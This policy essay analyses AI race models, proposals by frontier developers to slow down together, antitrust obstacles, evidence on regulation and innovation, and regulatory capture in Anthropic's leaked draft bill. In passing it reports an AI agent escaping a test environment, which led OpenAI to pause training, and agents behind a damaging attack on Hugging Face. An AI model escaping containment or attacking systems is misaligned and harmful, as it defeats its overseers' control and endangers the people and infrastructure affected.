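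Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. But either team can do better by cutting its safety level. If it cuts to 0.9 while the other still takes full precautions, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54.

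The teams stop cutting precautions when both have reached 0.5. A team that went on to 0.4 would again win 59.5 per cent of the time, but its payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.24. Neither team can do better by changing only its own choice, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Both are worse off than if they had kept full precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

In general, when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the equilibrium safety level is μ/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1. Here *n* is the number of teams, *e* is their enmity and μ is the highest possible capability. More teams or more enmity makes the race more dangerous. A wider range of capability makes it safer, because skill then decides the race more often and teams gain less by cutting corners. If capabilities in the example ranged from 0 to 2, both teams would take full precautions.

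Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. The leading team can then raise its safety level only to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity. If it went higher, the second team would do better to cut its own safety and overtake. A team that knows it is only slightly ahead therefore takes very few precautions. The table applies both results to capabilities between 0 and 1.

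| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if no capabilities are known | Average risk if all capabilities are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every case, which counts against using antitrust to create more frontier developers. But the percentages are not forecasts, because they depend heavily on the assumption that there is one race and the winner takes everything. In the present market, a developer that falls behind can catch up a few months later, so it has less reason to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every gain in safety slows a team down. Some safety work probably does, but an agent that cheats less is also a better product. Their model leaves out courts, regulators and customers who care about safety. On the other hand, the teams in the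 model know exactly how much risk they are taking, and a real developer that underestimates the danger might cut more corners than the model predicts.

Later models qualify these results. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri assumed that entry is expensive and found that only the most competitive teams would take part, so the number of racers is unlikely to be very large. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues modelled developers that copy whichever strategy has been most successful and may suffer a setback if they ignore safety. If one firm can achieve dominance soon, those that ignore safety tend to win, and society is worse off. If dominance is a long way off, society would gain from more risk-taking under some conditions, and forcing everyone to comply with safety rules would then do harm. The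 case for restraint therefore depends partly on how soon a firm could achieve dominance, which the developers themselves dispute.

### What developers do

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply. Several of these frameworks let a company take account of what its rivals do. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

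Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. It dropped its commitment not to train more capable models without adequate safeguards, and instead promised to delay only if it was leading the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues would predict, since in their model only a team with a comfortable lead can be careful without losing the race.

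There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If a rival has already released a dangerous model, a careful company that stays out of the market may give up its influence without making anyone safer. But if every company is allowed to relax its safeguards in response to the least careful one, a single careless release could lower standards throughout the industry. A company may also never use its clause, so the clauses are only weak evidence of how companies act.

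Seven independent experts graded nine companies for the summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Anthropic came first, leading in five of the six areas. But Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports that the industry as a whole failed on "existential" threats, or dangers to humanity's survival. Krishan adds that companies had reversed bans on military use and abandoned red lines (things they had said they would not do).

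The institute campaigns for regulation, so it has some interest in poor grades, though it left the grading to outsiders. The results suggest that competition neither punishes all caution nor reliably rewards it. Anthropic, the most careful company, is among the most successful, but the others have not caught up in caution, and companies are withdrawing commitments. The military reversals may also have little to do with competition. Armed forces are large customers that want fewer restrictions, so companies may simply be giving them what they ask for.

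Companies sometimes slow down on their own. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the company described the pause as coming "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. These delays are evidence against the bleakest version of the race model, but they last only weeks, and it is not yet known whether a developer would hold back for a year while its rivals went ahead.

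### Proposals to slow down together

Employees of several leading developers acknowledged the problem in July 2026, in a statement citing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. On 12 September Amodei proposed a way around it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for acting now: AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face persuaded him that a more capable group of agents that behaved no better could do catastrophic damage. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers use the time well.

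His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so that the evaluators can check whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for the others. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The second step is the one that would change the race model, because a team loses less by holding back when it knows its rivals are holding back too.

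Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, publicly agreed with Amodei on the same day. Others objected to who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but disagrees that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its head, proposed a slowdown. A slowdown that froze the current ranking would benefit the leading company, though that doesn't mean Amodei was insincere.

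Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made their own proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They credit competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power, but also want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

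They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's figures a week earlier. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him acknowledging that they would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Armstrong and colleagues' result about information suggests a further drawback, since developers that learn how close their rivals are may race harder. Publishing the figures is easier to justify if they support a limit that the developers keep.

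Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but gave three reasons why loss would be a poor basis for a limit. First, loss reflects only the initial stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for completing tasks well, has greatly improved capabilities with almost no change in loss. Second, a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model. Third, a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous path. He still considers loss a far better measure than the amount of computing power used in training. *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026)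 quotes Kaplan's three reasons in full.

Ivanov quantified the first objection in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capability rose about 52 per cent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (margin of error 35 to 75 per cent). If this applies to the leading closed models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, and a cap would give developers a reason to put more effort into whatever it did not restrict.

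### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. A promise by four developers to release better models more slowly looks much like an agreement to limit output.

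An agreement between AI companies to restrict releases may break US antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An agreement on how to test models would be much easier to defend, since it could help buyers compare products and would leave each company free to decide what to release.

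On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they argue the companies agreed to slow down, largely through the public statements of 12 September, and that subscribers will get less for their money. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation either.

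The plaintiffs will have to prove that there was an agreement, and a favourable public reply to an essay is not obviously a commitment to act. They may also struggle to show a loss, because OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing models after first calling for a slower pace. But a weak case can discourage cooperation. Winning plaintiffs in antitrust suits can recover three times their losses, so a company's lawyers may well advise against even harmless meetings.

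Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver, writing that the government should mediate the companies' discussions "or at least enable" them. Huamani reports that Altman held that safety work need not wait for a waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The administration's phrase "moat-digging" implies that the companies want protection from new rivals. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and antitrust exemptions.

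Critics who want stricter control of the industry were just as suspicious. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. The law professor Zephyr Teachout, in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), sees it as an attempt to escape ordinary law, like the industry's requests for its own regulator and for federal law to override state law. The suspicion has some economic basis, because each new model is expensive and companies that agreed to release fewer could save money and keep prices up, whatever the effect on safety. An exemption that covered only testing, incident reports and security would tempt companies much less, but it would not allow the slowdown that Amodei wants.

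Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the antitrust agencies. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes the answers without giving a count. Several experts recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies, before they carry out a plan, whether it intends to challenge it. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the engineers' case might prevent officials from weighing safety against competition at all. A letter could then reassure companies only about agreements that didn't suppress much competition.

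Pachocki's version, in which each company would adopt the common limits individually, may be an attempt to stay within the law. But the more each company's restraint depended on assurances from the others, the more it would resemble an agreement. Without such assurances, each company would again have to worry about being overtaken. Legislation would avoid this problem, because companies that slow down to comply with a statute have not made an agreement with one another. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei calls for such a law, with a government agency able to stop a training run, whereas Parekh points out that Altman and Brockman named no enforcer.

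## Does regulation stifle innovation or protect the largest firms?

A law of the kind Amodei wants would avoid the antitrust problem, but some critics think regulation would slow useful inventions along with dangerous ones. Others think it would favour the largest developers, which can afford compliance departments that their smaller rivals can't. Most of the evidence on both points comes from labour law and data protection, because rules for AI are too new to have produced much.

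### How rules hold innovation back, and how they help it

Delay is the most obvious drawback of regulation. If a developer waits six months for approval, its customers go without the product, and the developer keeps paying its staff while earning nothing from their work. Rules also bring fixed costs, which don't depend on how much a company sells. Someone has to write the risk assessment and keep the test records even if the product later fails.

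Uncertainty about the law can do as much harm as strictness. A start-up that doesn't know whether officials will class its product as dangerous can't tell investors what the product will cost to sell. Uncertainty hurts large companies too. Export controls shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models in the summer of 2026, after a rapid series of phone calls between officials and executives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Some in the industry worried that officials could also restrict their technology on a whim.

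The harm from forbidding an experiment is the hardest to see. If the law stops a hospital from letting an AI system adjust drug doses, even under supervision, nobody finds out whether the system would have done better than the doctors.

Rules can also help. A bank that can't judge the safety of a start-up's AI agent may buy from a famous company instead, or not buy at all. It might trust the start-up if a competent regulator had checked the agent. Common standards save money when they let a developer run one set of tests for all its customers. Rules can redirect research as well. After Congress tightened the limits on car exhaust in 1970, manufacturers put engineers to work on catalytic converters, and most new American cars had one by 1975. Safeguards against misuse may need a similar push, since most customers have little reason to pay for them.

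### French firms with 49 employees

Before 2018, a French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council, spend a minimum amount on training and share profits with its staff, among other duties. It also had to draw up a plan with the labour ministry if it wanted to dismiss workers collectively. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2021), in *Regulation chills minor (but not radical) technological innovations*, call this a "veritable tsunami" of labour laws. The threshold is useful to economists because a firm with 49 employees resembles a firm with 50 in most other ways.

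The three economists measured innovation by patents. An early version of their study covered more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007, according to ITIF (2021), an American technology think tank. The share of firms that innovated dropped sharply just below the threshold of 50 employees. Firms usually innovate more when demand for their products rises for reasons outside their control, but the economists found that firms just below the threshold responded much less.

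The likely reason is that a successful invention makes a firm grow. If a firm with 48 employees develops a better product and has to hire three people to make it, the firm takes on all the duties at once. These duties act like a tax on the growth that innovation brings, so some firms don't try to innovate.

In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) fitted a mathematical model to these data to estimate the effect on the whole economy. In the working-paper version, they estimated that regulation reduced innovation by about 5.4 per cent, which was as bad for households as losing 2.2 per cent of their consumption. About four-fifths of the fall in innovation came from each firm innovating less, and the rest from fewer new firms and a shift of activity towards small ones.

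The French labour duties that begin at 50 employees reduced only incremental innovation. Regulated firms may innovate less often, but their inventions tend to be more radical when they do. This makes sense if a breakthrough would take a firm far beyond 50 employees, because the duties are then small compared with the gain. The finding is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to regulate frontier AI developers, whose owners are hoping for much more than a slightly better product. However, French labour law did not restrict what firms could invent, whereas an AI law that forbade certain training runs could stop radical work directly.

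### Apps and start-ups after the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how organisations collect and use personal data. The European Union adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018. Fines can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. The GDPR is a closer precedent for AI rules than French labour law, because it regulates digital products and applies to foreign companies that serve Europeans.

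In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. They then modelled which apps people would use and which ones developers would find worth making. They estimated that, in the long run, the law reduced both app use and consumer surplus (the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it) by about a third.

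The apps that were never launched probably matter more than the ones that were withdrawn. An app whose developer abandons it to avoid paperwork may have had few users. But nobody can tell in advance which new apps will become popular, so fewer launches should mean fewer successes.

Two computer scientists, Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns, disputed the estimate in a response published by the University of Oxford (2022). They pointed out that the study omitted an important variable and had no control group of comparable apps unaffected by the GDPR. They thought the study probably overestimated the exits and that other changes in the Play Store might explain them better. For instance, if Google was clearing out neglected apps around the same time, many would have disappeared even without the GDPR. The objection is serious, but a good control group would be hard to find because the GDPR also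 applies to American apps with European users.

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture capital investment in young technology firms in the EU with investment in those in the United States and the rest of the world. The data ran from more than two years before the EU adopted the GDPR to almost a year after enforcement began, according to INFORMS, the paper's publisher. Once enforcement began, European firms made fewer deals and raised less money than the others. The effect was strongest for newer firms, firms that relied on data and firms that sold to consumers. It was much weaker between 2016 and 2018, when the law existed but companies didn't yet have to obey it.

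According to a PR Newswire press release about an earlier version of the paper, the number of EU deals per month fell by 26.1 per cent and the average amount per deal by 33.8 per cent. If both figures apply to the same deals, total investment fell by about half (0.739 × 0.662 = 0.49). The Data Catalyst Institute, which issued the release and funded two of the researchers, used the findings to warn against government restrictions on data, but acknowledged that the long-run effect is unclear.

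Comparing Europe with America can exaggerate the loss of investment. If an investor moves $10 million from Berlin to Boston, the gap between the two cities widens by $20 million, but Berlin has lost only $10 million and the world has lost none. Europe may also have lost some expertise. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that established American investors became less likely to lead European deals or to finance them alone, and the lead investor usually does most of the work of assessing a company.

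These studies are fairly strong evidence that the GDPR discouraged some new products, at least for a while. They don't show that it was a mistake, because none of them puts a value on the privacy people gained.

### Does regulation explain why Europe is behind?

American politicians often blame Europe's rules for its weak technology industry. Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in early 2025 that these rules had made the EU "late to the race", according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025). He urged Europe to copy America's free-market approach.

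In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, Bradford (2024), a law professor at Columbia, accepts that the United States is ahead of Europe but argues that the reasons are more fundamental than digital regulation. European start-ups face many national markets, each with its own laws and often its own language. They have less access to venture capital. Bankruptcy law is harsher on founders who fail, and Europe attracts fewer talented immigrants. Bradford therefore thinks that governments don't have to choose between regulation and innovation.

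The timing supports Bradford's argument. Google, Amazon and Facebook were already dominant when the GDPR took effect, so the law can't explain why none of them was European. But this doesn't refute the venture-capital study, which examined whether investment fell after 2018, not why it was low to begin with. The GDPR could have weakened an industry that was already weak. Repealing it probably wouldn't produce a European company the size of Google, but it might lead to a few more start-ups.

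### Why there is so little evidence on AI rules

Hardly anyone has measured how AI rules themselves affect innovation, mainly because few have been in force for long. California's SB 53, which requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, took effect in January 2026. Even with more data, its effect might be hard to detect, because it partly requires companies to continue what they were already doing. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had already adopted practices similar to its own.

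The EU's AI Act should eventually offer a better test. It sets stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Their providers must manage risks, document how the systems work and make human oversight possible. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. They are now due to start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

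The main argument for postponement was that the technical standards weren't ready. Companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly what the rules required, which is expensive. But companies that had prepared on time spent money earlier than they needed to, and they may be slower to prepare for the next deadline. The amendment came into force only six days before the original deadline, although the European Commission had proposed a delay the previous November. It also added a restriction, a ban on AI apps that make fake nude images of real people.

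CERRE's *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026) reports that the debate has intensified as Europeans worry about their competitiveness. CERRE is a research centre whose members include regulators and companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Until someone studies AI rules directly, the effects of the GDPR are probably the best guide to how such rules would affect start-ups that sell AI applications to consumers. They are a poorer guide for frontier developers, whose largest expense is computing power.

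### When is delay worth its cost?

Even a rule that slows innovation may be worth having if the danger is large enough. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model this choice in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a more productive new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology will turn out to be dangerous. If the danger appears, some sectors can return to the old technology, but others can't because they have come to depend on the new one.

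Each year without a disaster makes it a little more likely that the technology is safe. A sector that waits gives up some output but can still avoid the technology if it proves harmful. In the model, it is therefore best to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. Sectors where a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse should go first. For AI, this might mean using it to write advertisements well before using it to run a power grid.

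Acemoglu and Lensman also found that faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. Progress makes the technology more useful, which favours adopting it sooner. But if a more powerful technology also does proportionately more damage, and the damage is large, the extra danger can outweigh the extra benefit.

Without regulation, firms in the model adopt the new technology too quickly because they don't pay for all the damage it causes. Taxing the technology helps, but a uniform tax across sectors usually isn't enough because some sectors are more dangerous than others. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the economists tentatively prefer combining a tax on machine learning with restrictions on particular uses.

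The model assumes that society learns by waiting. But some dangers may appear only when people use the technology, in which case a ban also prevents society from learning about them. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, argues that liability and other measures that apply after harm occurs often work better than restrictions in advance. His argument is strongest when harm is modest and easy to trace, and much weaker when the harm is irreversible or too large for the company to pay for.

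Whether a regulator should hold back a new AI model for testing depends on how often testing catches dangerous models. Suppose a year's delay deprives society of 10 units of benefit, and the model has a 5 per cent chance of causing an irreversible loss of 400 units. The expected loss without testing is 0.05 × 400, or 20. If testing catches 80 per cent of dangerous cases, it prevents an expected loss of 16, a net gain of 6. If it catches only 40 per cent, it prevents an expected loss of 8, and society would have done better to release the model at once. In this example, testing has to catch at least half of the dangerous cases to justify the delay.

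The table shows the net gain from a year's delay for other chances of disaster.

| Chance of the loss | Testing catches 40% | Testing catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −8.4 | −6.8 |
| 5% | −2 | +6 |
| 10% | +6 | +22 |

Someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent should oppose the delay even if the tests are perfect, because the expected loss is only 4, while someone who puts it at 10 per cent should accept the delay even if the tests are poor. Much of the argument about pausing AI is over this probability, which nobody can measure reliably.

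People who disagree about the danger can still agree on better and quicker tests. If the regulator could finish testing in six months without missing more cases, the loss from delay would fall from 10 to 5, and at a 5 per cent chance of disaster even the weaker tests would prevent more expected loss than they caused. Whether the harm can be reversed also matters. If the developer could withdraw the model after a loss of only 40, the expected loss at the same 5 per cent chance would be 2, too little to justify a year-long test.

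The example leaves out false alarms, where the regulator blocks a safe model. Drug regulators make the same kind of mistake when they reject a medicine that would have worked. The example also assumes that no other developer releases an equally dangerous model during the year. If one did, society would bear the losses from the delay and might suffer the disaster anyway.

### Who can afford to comply?

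The same rule can ruin a small company while barely affecting a large one. Suppose compliance costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 50 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 million, but 0.05 per cent for one with revenue of $10 billion. If each company previously kept 20 per cent of its revenue as profit, the small one goes from a profit of $2 million to a loss of $3 million, while the large one's profit falls from $2 billion to $1.995 billion. The small company may have to close or sell itself to the large one.

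In practice, some compliance costs grow with size, since a company with more products has more to test. The effect of these costs also depends on the kind of company. A frontier developer that spends $1 billion to train a model won't give up over another $5 million in compliance costs, so costs of this size would barely change the number of frontier developers. But the same $5 million could easily bankrupt a company with twenty employees that sells an AI booking system to dentists.

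The GDPR provides some evidence that large companies gain from such rules. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked how more than 27,000 of the world's most popular websites used outside vendors for tasks such as placing advertisements and counting visitors. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of these vendors for visitors from the EU fell by 15 per cent. The websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration among vendors, measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, rose by 17 per cent.

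Most of the increase in concentration came from vendors that use personal data, and Google and Facebook gained share. Johnson and colleagues ruled out consent pop-ups as the cause. Website owners who worry about fines may feel safer with a well-known vendor. The overall rise in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, but the researchers found that it lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely. The GDPR therefore helped the largest firms most where enforcement seemed most likely, but it did not create a permanent monopoly across the whole market.

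### Regulatory capture

A rule can favour large companies by accident, but a more cynical explanation is regulatory capture, the tendency of a regulator to serve the industry it regulates. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because the state can do things for them that they can't do themselves, such as keeping out new competitors.

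Stigler's explanation is that the companies a rule benefits have more reason to lobby than the customers who pay for it. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $1 a year each and gives five companies an extra $20 million each. No customer would hire a lobbyist to save a dollar, and most would never hear of the rule. But each company could spend several million dollars defending it and still profit. Politicians therefore hear mainly from the companies, which can also offer votes and campaign money.

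One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because heavy lorries took their business. The limits tended to be higher in states where farmers owned many lorries, and in states where railways carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from lorries. This suggests the limits depended on the strength of the interest groups as well as the state of the roads.

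A regulator can be captured without bribery if it relies on companies for information that nobody else has, hires their former employees, or has officials who hope to work for them later. All three are likely in AI, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft is a useful test of Stigler's theory because it shows what a leading developer asks for when it drafts the law itself. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft reflected proposals the company had been advocating since June.

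The draft would require frontier developers to write safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Independent evaluators would periodically assess developers and their models. A developer could pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the kinds named in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

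Under the draft bill described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), blocking a model would be difficult. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws in place.

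Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that evaluators could certify themselves under the draft, while the FRONTIER Act sets standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete for business by offering the cheapest and least troublesome checks, which would lower the standard of evaluation.

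The draft's instructions to the judge also favoured the developer. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft didn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Calvin thinks the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is today. The Commerce Department also couldn't set or update safety standards, so any stricter rules would need another act of Congress.

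Hashim does credit the draft with some improvements over the FRONTIER Act. The draft has good provisions on companies' security, and it deals with models that escape and with AI that automates AI research.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal government work, defended the draft in a statement quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said the damage thresholds came from California law and that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse. But he agreed that the bar "can’t be so high that the power never gets used". He promised to revise the section on state law so that states would keep an important role in areas such as standards for evaluators.

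Cimino compared the court procedure with how officials handle urgent dangers at work. Mowshowitz replied that in those cases a judge can stop the activity immediately, without notifying the employer, and hear the arguments afterwards. He wants the same for AI models, because some mistakes with them may be permanent. He also points out that an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information inside the company.

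The draft supports part of the theory of capture. A company asked for weak powers over itself, evaluators it could choose and pay, and limits on states that might be stricter. But the most familiar kind of capture, in which large firms use rules to keep out small ones, is largely missing. The policy framework behind the bill (Anthropic, 2026) would apply only to very large developers, so a start-up would have no new duties. The theory is hard to disprove because weak rules can benefit a leading company as much as strict ones, so almost any bill that a company likes can count as evidence of capture.

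Fear of the government is another plausible explanation. Officials had shut down two of Anthropic's models only months earlier, and Hashim thinks the company was mainly trying to protect itself from a capricious administration. A truly independent judge would be a sensible protection against that. But fear of the government doesn't explain why the evaluators needed no licence, and that provision is harder to defend.

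Large developers also disagree with one another. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supported a Massachusetts bill to which OpenAI objected. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million early in 2026 to a group that backs candidates who favour safety rules. A rival group with billionaire backers planned to spend $125 million on candidates who want lighter regulation. If strict rules clearly benefited the largest companies, one would expect more of the industry's money to go to candidates who favour them.

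Anthropic had not yet achieved regulatory capture. Its draft was a request, and within days of the leak the company promised to rewrite part of it. Stigler's theory works best when the public isn't watching, and many people were watching in October 2026. Five years from now, they may be less attentive to the details of how an agency approves evaluators.

### Size thresholds, exemptions and independent funding

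The usual answer to the problem of fixed costs is to exempt small companies. Anthropic's framework would cover a developer only if it trained models using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either had more than $500 million in annual revenue from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. For a developer that met the revenue threshold, a compliance cost of $5 million would be less than 1 per cent of annual revenue.

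A threshold can discourage growth, as it did in France. One remedy is to increase the duties in steps as revenue rises. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* discusses an early congressional draft that had lighter duties for frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and heavier ones above $500 million. The French effect might be weak here, though, because a developer whose revenue doubles every year would have little reason to stop growing to save 1 per cent of it.

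A more worrying problem is that a small developer can be dangerous. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that American bills often define the companies they cover by the amount of computation used in training, along with cost or revenue. But training methods are becoming more efficient, so a model below the threshold may soon be able to do what only a much larger one can do now. Anthropic recognises this and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense. But someone would then have to test a model to find out whether the rules applied to it, and small developers would again be paying for tests.

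Exemptions for particular kinds of work have a similar weakness. A law that exempted all open-weight models would spare a university laboratory much paperwork, but it would also exempt any giant company that published its models' parameters, however dangerous those models were. Each exemption also gives companies something new to lobby for.

Exempting small companies does not make the evaluators of large ones independent. An evaluator whose fee doesn't depend on the result still wants the developer to hire it again. A public agency could instead choose the evaluator and pay for the work from a levy on developers. A levy of 0.05 per cent of revenue would take $5 million from the company with $10 billion in revenue and $5,000 from the company with $10 million. The levy would also solve much of the fixed-cost problem, at least for evaluations.

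A levy would give the agency money that legislators friendly to the industry couldn't easily cut. But an agency funded by a percentage of developers' revenue would have a reason to want them to grow. Congress could reduce that incentive by fixing the agency's total budget for several years and dividing the bill among developers according to their size.

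## When are regulators' decisions better than individuals'?

A regulator with secure, independent funding could still make worse decisions than the people it overrides. Its officials might know less about the choice, or care less about getting it right. Who decides better depends a good deal on whether the people making the choice would suffer from a mistake themselves.

### The case for individual choice

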